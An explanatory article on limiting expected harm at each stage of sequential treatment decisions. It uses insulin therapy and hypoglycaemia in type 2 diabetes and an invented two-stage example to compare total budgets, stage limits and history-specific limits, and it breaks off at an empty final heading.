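# Limiting expected harm at each stage of a sequence of decisions, and not only in total

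## What does it mean to limit harm at each decision?

Type 2 diabetes is a chronic disease that causes high blood sugar. Many patients eventually need insulin, a hormone that lowers it. Years of high blood sugar damage the eyes, kidneys and nerves. Stronger treatment makes that damage less likely, but it makes hypoglycaemia, an episode of dangerously low blood sugar, more likely. The American Diabetes Association's *Glycemic Goals and Hypoglycemia* (2024) divides these episodes into three levels. Level 1 is a reading below 70 milligrams per decilitre, and level 2 is a reading below 54. At level 3, the person needs someone else's help to recover, whatever the reading, and the episode can progress to seizure, coma or death. Rates are highest among people on intensive insulin therapy.

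Hypoglycaemia comes soon after the diabetes treatment that causes it, while the complications that good control prevents take years to develop. Doctors track the benefit with A1C, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the past two or three months. In the ACCORD trial, intensive treatment aimed at an A1C below 6.0% roughly tripled episodes of severe hypoglycaemia, according to *A Patient- and Function-Centric Model/Approach for Hypoglycemia Management in Older Adults*. The American Diabetes Association recommends an A1C test about every three months for people who have not reached their goal, and a review of past hypoglycaemia at every visit for anyone at risk of it. Treatment is therefore a sequence of decisions, and the doctor makes each one knowing how the earlier ones turned out.

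A limit on the harm from such a sequence can cover the whole course of treatment, so that a risky start is acceptable if the rest is safe enough. Alternatively, each decision can have its own limit. The same choice comes up in machine learning and safety regulation. Medical statisticians have written out both versions in detail, and their notation also works for the other fields.

### Stages, histories and policies

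A stage is one point in the sequence at which someone makes a decision and then observes its immediate results. DURABLE, a trial of insulin treatments, had two stages of 24 weeks each. In the first, patients were randomly assigned either a once-daily insulin or a mixture injected twice a day. In the second, those whose A1C was still 7.0% or higher were randomly assigned a more intensive treatment, and the rest kept the one they had. *Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimens Subject to Stagewise Risk Controls* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses these data to look for good treatment rules under a separate limit on harm at each stage.

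Four quantities describe stage $t$. The history $H_t$ is everything known about the patient when the stage begins, and the action $A_t$ is the treatment chosen. The benefit $Y_t$ and the harm $R_t$ are the results during that stage. In the DURABLE analysis, $Y_t$ is the fall in A1C and $R_t$ is the frequency of hypoglycaemia. Histories grow with each stage. In the two-stage case in *Risk-Aware Quantile Learning for Personalized Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Lei and Qu, 2026), the first history contains only the patient's condition at the start. The second adds the first treatment, its benefit, its side effects and the patient's condition afterwards. A doctor can therefore consider any harm from the first treatment when choosing the second.

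A policy is a rule that picks the action at every stage for every history. Medical statisticians call it a dynamic treatment regimen, or regime. Wang and Tom (2026), in *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, describe it as a sequence of decision rules, one for each decision point. For example, a simple policy might start everyone on the milder insulin and, after 24 weeks, switch patients to the stronger one only if they still have high A1C and have had no severe hypoglycaemia. Patients under this policy can receive different treatments because their histories differ. A patient's history can also limit the options, because some treatments have to continue once begun.

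The symbol $E^D[R_t]$ stands for the average harm that would occur at stage $t$ if the whole population followed the policy $D$. A randomised trial assigns treatments by chance, so the plain average of the recorded harm may differ from the average under any particular policy. Estimating $E^D[R_t]$ from the data therefore requires assumptions. Two of the assumptions that Wang and Tom list are that every kind of patient had some chance of receiving each available treatment, and that no unrecorded factor influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

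At the second stage the average runs over all the histories with which patients arrive there:

$$E^D[R_2] = \sum_h P^D(H_2 = h)\; E[R_2 \mid H_2 = h,\, A_2 = D_2(h)]$$

The first factor is the share of patients who reach stage 2 with history $h$ under the policy. The second is the average harm among those patients when they receive $D_2(h)$, the treatment the policy assigns.

The usual aim is to maximize the expected total benefit, $E^D[Y_1 + \dots + Y_T]$, over $T$ stages. Harm can be taken into account by subtracting it from the benefit, or by leaving the benefit unchanged and ruling out every policy that causes too much harm. Lei and Qu offer a version of the first approach, in which the penalty subtracted at each stage rises more and more steeply as side effects increase. Liu and colleagues prefer the second, arguing that the weights in a combined score are often subjective and that such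 a score cannot strictly control the risk. The objection about subjectivity is weaker, since someone has to choose the limit too. Where no clinical threshold exists, Lei and Qu set the limit at 85% of the harm in the observed data. The objection about control is stronger, because a large enough benefit can outweigh any amount of harm in a weighted score.

### Three forms of limit

A **total budget** puts one ceiling, $B$, on the expected harm of the whole sequence:

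$$E^D[R_1] + E^D[R_2] + \dots + E^D[R_T] \le B$$

The sum of the average harm at every stage must not exceed $B$, no matter how the harm is spread across the stages. Lei and Qu use this form over two stages, with a separate budget for each kind of side effect. *Controlling Cumulative Adverse Risk in Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimens* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also uses it, and applies it to a two-stage diabetes trial. The same four statisticians wrote the paper on separate limits.

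**Stage limits** put a ceiling $\tau_t$ on each stage:

$$E^D[R_t] \le \tau_t \quad \text{for every stage } t$$

At each stage, the average harm across everyone treated there must stay under that stage's ceiling. Low harm at one stage does not raise the ceiling at another. The ceilings can differ, and a stage can have none. In some of their DURABLE runs, Liu and colleagues limited harm only at the first stage.

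**History-specific limits** apply the ceiling to each kind of patient separately:

$$E[R_t \mid H_t = h,\, A_t = D_t(h)] \le \tau_t \quad \text{for every stage } t \text{ and every history } h$$

For every group of patients who arrive at stage $t$ with the same history, the average harm under the treatment the policy picks must stay under the ceiling. Patients at low risk can no longer offset patients at high risk. Liu and colleagues also define this conditional average and use it to work out the best rule, but their ceiling applies to the average over all patients.

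The difference matters more when patients vary more, and patients with diabetes vary a good deal. In *Estimation of individual beneficial and adverse effects of intensive glucose control*, Van der Leeuw, Visseren and colleagues (2016) used data from ADVANCE, a trial with 11,140 participants, to estimate how much intensive treatment would raise each participant's five-year chance of severe hypoglycaemia. The average increase in the trial was 1.1 percentage points, but the estimate was above 1 point for 36% of participants and below half a point for 29%. If a health service capped the increase at 1 point for each patient, it could not treat the 36% intensively. If it capped only the average increase at 1 point, it could not treat everyone intensively, but it could still treat some of the high-risk patients as long as enough others ran little or no extra risk.

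These individual estimates are rough. ADVANCE recorded only 231 first episodes of severe hypoglycaemia, and the statistical model predicted only moderately well who would have one, scoring 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A history-specific limit depends on such estimates, whereas a stage limit requires only the average. This is a practical argument for the stage limit, especially in studies of treatment sequences, which Liu and colleagues say usually have a few hundred subjects.

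If the ceilings match, meeting the history-specific limits implies meeting the stage limits, and meeting the stage limits implies meeting the total budget, but neither converse holds. If expected harm at stage $t$ is at most $\tau_t$ after every history, its average over histories is also at most $\tau_t$. If expected harm at every stage $t$ is at most $\tau_t$, the total is at most $B = \tau_1 + \dots + \tau_T$.

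Each of the three limits an average or a probability, so a policy can comply while some patients are harmed. For the second stage of DURABLE, Liu and colleagues set the ceiling at 0.334, the trial average, on a scale of hypoglycaemia events per four weeks. For the first stage they tried 0.893, 0.948 (the trial average) and 1.005. They had taken logarithms of the event counts because a few patients had extremely large ones, so these figures are not plain averages of events. Ceilings like these hold harm near or somewhat below its existing level, but they do not specify how it is spread among patients. Without the logarithms, one patient with ten episodes and nine with none would count the same as ten patients with one each.

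### A two-stage example

In an invented example, every patient receives either a mild or a strong treatment at each of two stages. Harm is a single event that either happens during a stage or does not, so the expected harm at a stage is the probability that the event happens during that stage.

| Treatment | Benefit at stage 1 | Benefit at stage 2 | Chance of harm at either stage |
|---|---|---|---|
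| Mild | 1 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Strong | 5 | 3 | 0.10 |

Strong treatment brings more benefit at both stages, and its advantage is larger at the first. The chance of harm depends only on the current treatment; this is a simple case of what Liu and colleagues call the acute-risk assumption, that harm at a stage comes from the decision at that stage and not from earlier ones. Because the patients are otherwise alike, two numbers are enough to describe a policy: the share $p_1$ who receive strong treatment at stage 1 and the share $p_2$ who receive it at stage 2. Then

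$$E[R_t] = 0.02 + 0.08\,p_t \qquad\text{and}\qquad E[Y_1 + Y_2] = 2 + 4p_1 + 2p_2$$

The first formula shows which stage limits are worth setting. If everybody gets mild treatment, the expected harm at a stage is 0.02, the lowest any policy can achieve. If everybody gets strong treatment, it is 0.10, so a limit of 0.10 or more changes nothing. The checks below use a limit of 0.06 at each stage, halfway between these values, and a total budget of 0.12, the sum of the two stage limits.

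One policy gives strong treatment to three quarters of patients at stage 1 and to one quarter at stage 2. Of 1,000 patients under this policy, 750 receive strong treatment at stage 1, and about 75 of them are harmed. The other 250 receive mild treatment, and about 5 are harmed. The total is about 80, so the expected harm at stage 1 is 0.08 per patient. At stage 2, strong treatment harms about 25 of 250 patients and mild treatment harms about 15 of 750, so the expected harm is 0.04. The expected benefit per patient is 4 at stage 1 and 1.5 at stage 2.

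Under the total budget, the policy passes because its expected harm is 0.08 + 0.04 = 0.12, exactly the amount allowed. This is the expected number of harmful events per patient, so a patient harmed at both stages counts twice. It is also an average over patients. Someone who receives strong treatment at both stages faces an expected 0.20 events, and someone who receives mild treatment twice faces 0.04. The budget limits the average, but does not limit either of these figures separately.

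Stage limits require a separate comparison at each of the two stages, and failing either one rules the policy out. At stage 1 the expected harm is 0.08, which is above the limit of 0.06, so the policy fails. At stage 2 the expected harm is 0.04, which is below the limit, but the unused 0.02 cannot offset the excess at stage 1.

A history-specific limit applies to the expected harm of the treatment each patient gets, rather than to an average over patients. In this example, a limit of 0.06 allows mild treatment, which has an expected harm of 0.02, but rules out strong treatment, which has an expected harm of 0.10. At each stage the policy gives some patients strong treatment, so it exceeds the limit at both stages, including stage 2, where it was well within the stage limit.

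The last check could be disputed if a lottery decides who gets strong treatment at stage 2. Before the draw, every patient faces the same risk, 0.04, so one could argue that nobody's risk exceeds the limit. The history-specific constraint as written above rules out this argument because it limits the harm given both the history and the treatment chosen. Anyone who sets such a limit in practice would have to decide whether a fair lottery makes a dangerous treatment acceptable. This question does not arise for stage limits or the total budget, since both depend only on the shares.

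A policy that meets its limits can still, by chance, do more harm than expected. If the expected harm at a stage is exactly 0.06, an average of 60 in every 1,000 patients would be harmed, and in nearly half of such groups the number would be higher. Only a limit of zero would rule out harm, and no policy could meet it here, because even the mild treatment carries a risk of 0.02.

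## What does a total budget allow that stage limits forbid, and what do the limits cost?

In the two-stage example, giving everyone mild treatment at both stages causes an expected 0.04 harmful events per patient. A total budget of 0.12 leaves another 0.08. Strong treatment adds 0.08 at either stage, so the budget allows an average of at most one strong treatment per patient, or $p_1 + p_2 \le 1$. Strong treatment adds 4 units of benefit at stage 1 and only 2 at stage 2, so the best policy gives it to everyone at stage 1 and nobody at stage 2. The expected benefit is 5 + 1 = 6, and the expected harm is 0.10 at stage 1 and 0.02 at stage 2.

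With a limit of 0.06 at each stage, at most half of the patients can have strong treatment at stage 1, and at most half at stage 2. The best policy gives it to exactly half at each stage. Its expected benefit is 3 + 2 = 5, and its expected harm is again 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.12.

The separate limits therefore reduce the benefit by one unit per patient without reducing total expected harm. Among 1,000 patients, either policy leads to about 120 harmful events, but about 100 of them happen at stage 1 under the total budget, compared with about 60 under the stage limits.

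| Constraint | Strong at stage 1 | Strong at stage 2 | Benefit | Harm at stage 1 | Harm at stage 2 | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total budget of 0.12 | 100% | 0% | 6 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Limit of 0.06 at each stage | 50% | 50% | 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Total budget of 0.10 | 75% | 0% | 5 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| History-specific limit of 0.06 | 0% | 0% | 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

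The same method works for more than two stages, as long as the patients are alike and each stage's results depend only on the treatment at that stage. Under a total budget, one ranks the stages by the benefit that strong treatment adds per unit of added harm, then assigns strong treatment from the top of the ranking down until the budget runs out. Under stage limits, the ranking is irrelevant because each stage has its own allowance, which no other stage can use.

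### Why splitting a budget can never raise the benefit

Any policy that meets the stage limits also meets a total budget equal to their sum, and the total budget allows some other policies too. The best policy under the total budget is therefore at least as good as the best policy under the stage limits. This holds even without the acute-risk assumption, when treatment at stage 1 can change the chance of harm at stage 2.

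Limits on single actions add up to a limit on the total, just as limits on averages do. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, considers software that learns to drive in simulated traffic, and proves that if the cost of each action stays under a threshold for that step, the cost of every run, not only the average run, stays under the sum of the thresholds. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Safe Score Matching*, use the strictest limit, which allows no step to violate the safety condition. The accumulated cost of violations is then zero, which fits within any budget. In neither setting does meeting the total budget guarantee that each step meets its limit, since a policy can keep to an expected budget and still take some unsafe actions.

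The size of the loss depends on how the budget is divided. Stage limits of 0.10 and 0.02 also add up to 0.12, and they permit the policy that was best under the total budget, so nothing is lost. In general, one can find such limits by solving the problem with a total budget and using the expected harm at each stage as that stage's limit. But by then the problem is already solved, and the stage limits add nothing to the solution. In practice people set a limit for some other reason, for example because they think 6 in 100 is the most harm that any one round of treatment should cause, and a limit chosen this way will match the efficient division only by luck.

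### The price of risk

The price of risk is the benefit gained for each additional expected harmful event that a limit allows. In the example, raising the stage 1 limit from 0.06 to 0.07 lets another eighth of the patients have strong treatment, which adds 0.5 to the average benefit. The price at stage 1 is 0.5 / 0.01 = 50. The same increase in the stage 2 limit adds 0.25, so the price there is 25.

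A total budget weighs harm against benefit at the same rate at every stage. When the budget is exactly 0.12, any rate from 25 to 50 units of benefit per unit of harm leads to the same policy. A slightly smaller budget would reduce the use of strong treatment at stage 1, losing 50 units of benefit per unit of harm avoided, while a slightly larger one would allow some strong treatment at stage 2, gaining 25 per unit of harm added. At a rate of 40, for example, the 0.08 of harm that strong treatment adds offsets 3.2 units of benefit. The treatment is worth that at stage 1, where it adds 4 units, but not at stage 2, where it adds 2.

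Prices also make it possible to prove that a policy is the best available. Take any price $\lambda \ge 0$ and consider the quantity

$$E^D[Y_1 + Y_2] - \lambda\,\big(E^D[R_1] + E^D[R_2] - B\big)$$

known as the Lagrangian. If a policy keeps within the budget, the bracket is zero or negative, so the Lagrangian is at least as large as the policy's benefit. The highest Lagrangian that any policy can reach is therefore a ceiling on the benefit of every policy within the budget. With $B = 0.12$ and $\lambda = 40$, the highest value is 6, reached by strong treatment at stage 1 and mild at stage 2. Since that policy is within the budget and has a benefit of 6, nothing can beat it. With stage limits there is one bracket and one price for each stage. At prices of 50 and 25, every policy in the example has a Lagrangian of exactly 5, so no policy that meets both limits can have a benefit above 5.

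A penalty on harm that closes the gap completely, as in the example, exists for a wide class of problems. The general model is the constrained Markov decision process, in which a policy maximizes expected reward while keeping one or more expected costs under their limits. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, shows that under suitable conditions there is no gap even when the number of states is infinite. For a fixed number of steps, *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) describes how to turn the problem into a linear program. The unknowns are how many times each action is expected to be taken in each state at each step, and both reward and cost are weighted sums of them. In the example, these unknowns are $p_1$ and $p_2$.

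*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) gives conditions that together guarantee that a policy is optimal. The policy has to meet every limit on harm. Each limit has a weight, zero or greater, that sets how heavily harm counts against an action, and each action has to be the best available once harm is counted this way. If the policy stays strictly below a limit, that limit's weight has to be zero, because relaxing the limit would gain nothing.

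Statisticians can replace the total budget with a penalty for harm, search for the right size of penalty, and then solve an ordinary problem without constraints. Liu and colleagues do this with a Lagrangian in their paper on cumulative risk.

### The efficiency objection

When an extra unit of allowed harm yields more benefit at one stage than at another, moving some of the allowance to that stage raises the total benefit without raising total expected harm. In the example, each unit moved from stage 2 to stage 1 gains 50 − 25 = 25 units of benefit. The best policy under the total budget moves 0.04 units, so it yields 0.04 × 25 = 1 more unit of benefit than the best policy under the stage limits.

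We can also express the loss as extra harm. A policy that gives strong treatment to three quarters of the patients at stage 1 and to nobody at stage 2 has a benefit of 5, the same as the best policy under the stage limits, but its total expected harm is 0.10 instead of 0.12. The stage limits therefore lead to about 20 more harmful events per 1,000 patients for the same benefit. To allow a benefit of 6, equal stage limits would have to rise to about 0.073 each, which would lead to about 147 harmful events per 1,000 patients instead of 120.

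This is the strongest efficiency argument against separate limits, and it is hard to answer within the example, which counts only total benefit and total harm. The stage limits do worse on those measures, and all they achieve is to move harm from stage 1 to stage 2. A defender has to explain why the timing matters. For instance, a patient badly harmed at stage 1 may not be able to enjoy the benefits of stage 2. Without such a reason, it is difficult to justify a safety rule that produces 20 extra injuries for the same benefit.

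The argument depends on knowing which stage offers more benefit per unit of harm. Someone who sets limits before the trial data are in may not know this, and so may not know which stage should get more of the allowance. That makes the loss harder to avoid, but it is no reason to think that equal limits are right.

### What happens without a lottery?

The solution under the stage limits gives strong treatment to half of a group of patients who are all alike, so the half has to be chosen by lottery. Without a lottery, a policy has to treat everyone the same at each stage. Strong treatment for everyone breaks the 0.06 limit, so everyone gets mild treatment at both stages and the benefit is 2. Ruling out lotteries doesn't reduce the benefit under the total budget of 0.12, because the best policy there doesn't use one. The stage limits therefore reduce the benefit by 4 units when lotteries are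 ruled out, compared with 1 unit when they are allowed.

Losses of this kind are common in constrained problems. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives an example with two states, left and right, in which only the first step counts. The goal is to maximize one reward while keeping the average of a second reward at or above zero. Moving from left to right adds 1 to the first reward and subtracts 1 from the second. Staying on the right adds 1 to both, and staying on the left adds nothing to either. If the process starts on the left three quarters of the time, the best policy there is to move with probability 1/3 and stay otherwise, which gives an average first reward of 0.5. Always staying gives only 0.25, and always moving breaks the constraint.

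The post also shows that knowing the right prices is not enough to find the policy, because the share of patients given each treatment also has to be right. At prices of 50 and 25 in the treatment example, strong and mild treatment are exactly tied at both stages, so a doctor who knew only the prices could treat everyone strongly and break both limits.

Few lotteries are necessary. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, which covers problems where later rewards count for less, proves that with $M$ constraints an optimal policy needs at most $M$ more actions than a policy without randomisation. The treatment example fits this pattern, since it needs two lotteries under two stage limits, one at each stage, and at most one under a total budget. With a budget of 0.10, for example, the only lottery is at stage 1.

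A single random draw at the start can also replace separate draws at each stage. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) shows that its optimal policy for sensors with limited resources is a mixture of a few deterministic policies, one of which is chosen by a single random draw. In the treatment example, half the patients could have strong treatment and then mild, and the other half the reverse. Each patient would face an expected 0.12 harmful events. With a separate coin toss at each stage, a quarter of the patients would get strong treatment twice and face 0.20, and another quarter would get mild treatment twice and face 0.04. Both schemes meet the stage limits and have a benefit of 5, but the limits do not determine which scheme is fairer.

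Lotteries can be hard to defend in public, and the same post mentions accountability and explainability as problems when a system decides at random how to treat people. Differences between patients can make lotteries unnecessary. Liu and colleagues assume in their main theorem on stage limits that the ratio of added benefit to added harm varies continuously from patient to patient. A rule can then give the stronger treatment to everyone whose ratio is above a cut-off, the price of risk, which can be set wherever the limit requires.

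### Trading between patients at the same stage

Stage limits prevent doctors from trading harm between stages, but not between patients within a stage. Suppose half of the patients at stage 1 are frail. Strong treatment harms 14% of frail patients and 6% of the others, which is still 10% on average. Mild treatment harms 2% of each group, and the benefits are as before.

Strong treatment now adds 4 units of benefit and 0.04 of harm in a robust patient, or 100 units of benefit per unit of harm. In a frail patient, the same added benefit comes with 0.12 of harm, or about 33 units of benefit per unit of harm. The best policy under a stage limit of 0.06 therefore gives strong treatment to robust patients first. Of 600 patients, all 300 robust ones get it, and about 18 of them suffer harm. The limit also allows strong treatment for 100 of the 300 frail patients, of whom about 14 suffer harm. The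 other 200 get mild treatment, which harms about 4. The total is 36 out of 600, which is exactly the limit of 0.06.

Although 100 frail patients face a risk of 0.14, more than twice the limit, the policy still meets the limit because other patients face less risk. The average benefit at stage 1 is about 3.67, compared with 3 when all patients were alike, so the limit reduces the benefit less when doctors can tell patients apart.

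A history-specific limit of 0.06 stops this trade. The robust patients can still have strong treatment, since their risk is exactly 0.06, but no frail patient can. The benefit at stage 1 falls to 3, and the number of patients harmed falls from 36 to 24. Unlike dividing the budget between stages in the earlier example, this limit prevents some expected harm, because the robust patients' unused allowance cannot go to anyone else. A stage limit of 0.04 would lead to the same policy here, since treating only the robust patients is also the most efficient way to use a smaller allowance. The two kinds of limit differ more when the people at highest risk also have the most to gain.

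*Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates* (2025) derives this kind of rule for a single decision. A limit on the share of people harmed corresponds to a risk-aversion factor, and the best rule treats a person if the expected gain exceeds that factor times the person's chance of harm from the treatment. With a factor of about 33, the expected gain from strong treatment clearly exceeds this product for the robust patients above and exactly equals it for the frail ones, so only some of the frail patients receive it.

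In the original example, a history-specific limit of 0.06 allows only mild treatment, with a benefit of 2. If a regulator agrees to measure each patient's risk before a lottery instead of after it, every patient can have an even chance of strong treatment at each stage. The expected harm at each stage is then 0.06, and the benefit returns to 5. Stage 2 needs a new lottery. If patients swapped treatments instead, those who had mild treatment at stage 1 would be certain to get strong treatment at stage 2, and their risk of 0.10 would exceed the limit.

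### When the limits coincide, have no effect or are impossible to meet

Stage limits lose no benefit if an extra unit of risk adds the same benefit at every stage. If strong treatment added 4 units of benefit at stage 2 as well as at stage 1, treating half of the patients strongly at each stage would have a benefit of 6, and so would any other way of using the 0.12. When patients vary smoothly, limits that differ slightly from the efficient division may also lose little. The benefit from an extra unit of risk at a stage then falls gradually as its limit rises, so near the efficient division it is almost equal across stages. In the original example all patients are alike, so this benefit does not change gradually, and the loss is proportional to the amount of allowance moved from one stage to another.

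A limit can also be too loose to have any effect. Liu and colleagues define two benchmarks for each stage: the lowest harm that any rule can achieve there, and the harm that results from pursuing benefit with no regard for risk. In the original example, these are 0.02 and 0.10. A stage limit at or above the higher benchmark does not reduce the benefit, and in the example neither does a total budget of 0.20 or more.

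No policy can meet a limit below the lower benchmark. This can happen at one stage even when the total budget is easy to meet. Suppose treatment has to begin with an operation that harms 8% of patients even in its safest version, and stage 2 is as before. No policy can then meet a limit of 0.06 at each stage, but a total budget of 0.12 allows the operation, mild treatment at stage 2, and strong treatment for a quarter of the patients there. The decision-maker can choose between versions of the operation but cannot bring its harm below 8%. Chong and colleagues conclude from a different example that constraints should apply only to things the decision-maker controls.

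Ceilings slightly above the minimum can be met, but doing so can sacrifice a lot of benefit. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) proves an upper bound on the price of risk that depends on how far below the limit some safe policy can stay. In the treatment example, the price is at most the benefit lost by using the safe policy instead of the best permitted one, divided by the safe policy's margin below the ceiling. As the ceiling approaches the minimum, this margin shrinks and the bound allows a higher price. With frail and robust patients, the price at stage 1 is about 33 when the ceiling is 0.06 and 100 when it is below 0.04, because further tightening then takes strong treatment away from the patients for whom it is most worthwhile.

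One way to avoid setting limits that no policy can meet is to count only the harm that a treatment adds. *Policy learning under constraint* (Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues, 2026) requires the probability of an adverse event to stay within a fixed margin of what it would be if nobody were treated. Treating nobody always meets this limit, so at least one policy is permitted. For the operation, a margin of 0.04 above the safest version would allow total harm of 0.12 at stage 1. Doctors could comply, but the limit would let patients face twice the risk that the original ceiling of 0.06 allowed.

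## Why might later safety fail to make up for earlier harm?

A total budget is enough when the stage at which a harm occurs makes no difference. Suppose a long treatment sometimes causes a mild headache. Two headaches are twice as bad as one, whether or not they come in the same month. The same patient has the early headaches and enjoys the quieter months later. Each headache passes without lasting effects, and the doctor learns nothing new about the treatment from the early ones. One doctor is responsible for the whole course. A separate limit for each month would then only reduce the benefit, as the stage limits did in the two-stage example.

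Five arguments for separate limits each depend on one of these conditions being false. An argument can show that timing matters and still be a better reason for some other remedy, such as a penalty that grows with severity, a limit for each person or a cap on the worst outcome.

### Damage that rises faster than exposure

Suppose the damage a drug does at each stage equals the square of the dose. Taking 10 units at the first stage and none at the second does 100 units of damage, while splitting the same total into two doses of 5 does 50. When each added unit of a dose does more damage than the last, and the body recovers between stages, an even split does the least damage. This is one reason to limit short-term exposure to workplace chemicals as well as average exposure over longer periods.

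A ceiling of 5 on the average dose at each stage rules out 10 followed by 0, but it does not guarantee the lower damage:

| Doses | Average dose at stage 1 | Average dose at stage 2 | Average total damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, then 0, for everyone | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| 5, then 5, for everyone | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| At each stage, 10 for half the patients and 0 for the rest | 5 | 5 | 100 |

The third policy meets the stage limits but does as much damage as the first. It is better to measure damage instead of dose. A total budget of 50 units of expected damage permits only the second policy, and so does a limit of 5 on each person's dose at each stage. If the body does not recover, and damage depends on the square of the accumulated dose, then a dose of 10 followed by 0 does 100 units of damage, and so does 5 followed by 5. Spreading the dose then does not reduce the damage, and each person needs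 a lifetime limit.

A stage limit on average harm fits one version of the argument, in which patients compete for the same help. If a hospital can handle 60 emergencies in a period but not 100, then 100 emergencies at stage 1 and 20 at stage 2 may lead to deaths that 60 at each stage would not. The damage then rises faster than the number of people harmed, and a stage limit controls that number.

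### Do repeated episodes of hypoglycaemia do growing damage?

The largest study of severe hypoglycaemia does not show damage that accelerates with each episode. In *Severe hypoglycemia and the risk of cardiovascular disease and mortality*, Yun, Park and colleagues (2019) counted severe episodes among 1.57 million Koreans with type 2 diabetes over three years, then followed them for an average of 5.7 years. After adjustment for age, medication and other illnesses, patients with one episode died at 1.98 times the rate of patients with none, compared with 2.39 times for two episodes and 3.28 times for three or more. If the excess over 1 had grown in proportion to the number of episodes, the ratio for two would have been about 3.0, and if it had grown with the square, about 4.9. For heart attacks, the ratio was 1.86 for both two episodes and three or more.

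In the ADVANCE trial, Li, Grobbee and colleagues found that patients with severe hypoglycaemia died at 2.69 times the rate of the others, but found no relationship between repeated episodes and death. Severe episodes were rare, so the trial could easily have missed such a relationship.

Milder episodes of hypoglycaemia may do harm only above a certain frequency. Heller, Geybels and colleagues (2021), in *A higher non-severe hypoglycaemia rate is associated with an increased risk*, analysed LEADER, a trial of the diabetes drug liraglutide with 9,340 participants. People who had 2 to 11 non-severe episodes a year had no higher risk of death or major cardiovascular events than those who had fewer than two. People who had 12 or more died of cardiovascular causes at about twice the rate of those who had fewer than two. That estimate rests on only 12 deaths in the top group, and after adjustment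 for kidney function and other characteristics, the data were also consistent with no effect.

*The Impact of Frequent and Unrecognized Hypoglycemia on Mortality* (Seaquist, Miller and colleagues, 2012), however, found that intensively treated participants in the ACCORD trial were slightly less likely to die if they had mild hypoglycemic episodes more often. One possible reason is that repeated episodes dull the hormonal response that strains the heart. Another is that some participants with few episodes had conditions, such as cognitive impairment, that raised their risk of death and made it hard to follow a demanding treatment.

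It is also unclear how many of these deaths hypoglycaemia causes. A review of seven studies found a consistent link between severe episodes and later cardiovascular events and death (Haroon, Anika and colleagues, 2026, *Hypoglycemia and Long-Term Cardiovascular Outcomes in Diabetes Mellitus*), but frail patients have more hypoglycaemia and would die sooner anyway. In ADVANCE, severe hypoglycaemia was also associated with more respiratory, digestive and skin conditions, which suggests general frailty. A trial in type 1 diabetes provides further evidence against a strong causal effect. Intensive treatment doubled or tripled severe episodes, yet the intensively treated group had somewhat fewer cardiovascular events (Ferhatbegović, Bećirović and colleagues, 2026, *Clinical and pathophysiological links between hypoglycemia and cardiovascular risk*).

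The case for rising damage is better within a single episode. The risk of brain cell death increases progressively as blood sugar falls, according to *Predictors of consciousness improvement in patients with hypoglycemic encephalopathy*. This supports a penalty that grows with the depth and length of an episode. If the LEADER threshold is real, it supports a limit for each person. LEADER participants had 27,933 non-severe episodes in 35,563 patient-years, or about 0.8 per person per year. A limit of one a year on the average would have permitted this, even though 395 participants reached a rate of at least 12 a year at some point.

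Liu and colleagues took logarithms of the DURABLE event counts, which conflicts with the argument because each further episode a patient has then adds less to the score. If one is added to each count first, so that zero episodes score zero, ten patients with one episode each score 6.9 in total, while one patient with ten episodes scores 2.4. A limit on this measure is therefore more lenient when the same number of episodes falls on fewer people.

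### When the people harmed are not the people spared

The people who benefit from low risk at stage 2 may not be the same people who faced high risk at stage 1. In DURABLE, 1,360 patients went through stage 1, but only the 579 who had missed their blood sugar target faced a new choice of treatment at stage 2. If a policy allowed extra risk at stage 1 and compensated with a safer treatment at stage 2, the other 781 patients would face the extra risk without receiving the safer treatment.

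The complaint is weaker if everyone goes through both stages. In the two-stage example, giving strong treatment first and mild treatment second exposes each patient to a risk of 0.10 and then 0.02. Compared with an even chance of strong treatment at each stage, every patient faces 0.04 more risk now in return for 0.04 less later. Nobody yet knows who will be harmed, so the exchange treats everyone alike.

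About 100 of 1,000 patients are harmed at stage 1, and nine tenths of the benefit of safety at stage 2 goes to the other 900. Someone who judges fairness by results may object to this, but stage limits do not remove the objection either. Under stage limits of 0.06, about 60 patients are harmed at stage 1, and most of those who remain safe at stage 2 are still people who were not harmed earlier.

Stage limits help when the population changes between stages. If a clinic treats one group this year and another next year, a yearly limit stops it from exposing the first group to high risk and offsetting that with low risk to the second. But the limit applies to each group as a whole, so harm can still fall mainly on some of its members.

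Episodes of low blood sugar often cluster in the same patients with diabetes. Edridge, Dunkley and colleagues (2015), in *Prevalence and Incidence of Hypoglycaemia in 532,542 People with Type 2 Diabetes*, put the average among insulin users at 23 mild or moderate episodes a year, although only half of them had any. Ruan, Moysova and colleagues (2020), in *Inpatient hypoglycaemia*, found that blood sugar fell below 54 milligrams per decilitre in 9.6% of 32,758 admissions of patients with diabetes to hospitals in Oxford. Among type 2 patients, the figure ranged from 1.5% for those taking only metformin, a common first drug for diabetes, to 33% for those taking three kinds of insulin together. Of the type 2 admissions with at least one such episode, 39% had more than one.

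A 10% limit on the average risk across all admissions would have required no change, even for the patients at 33%. Part of their higher risk probably comes from more serious illness, so the hospital might not be able to bring it down to 10%. But someone concerned about who bears the harm would want to look at this group separately, which a limit on the average does not require.

Early harm can also make later harm more likely. Ferhatbegović and colleagues explain that repeated hypoglycaemia weakens the hormonal response and warning symptoms that normally help people correct low blood sugar, which raises the risk of another severe episode. Avoiding hypoglycaemia for a time can restore these defences. A history-specific limit at stage 2 would protect patients who have had earlier episodes, but a clinic could meet a stage limit by making treatment safer for everyone else.

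### Harm that cannot be repaired

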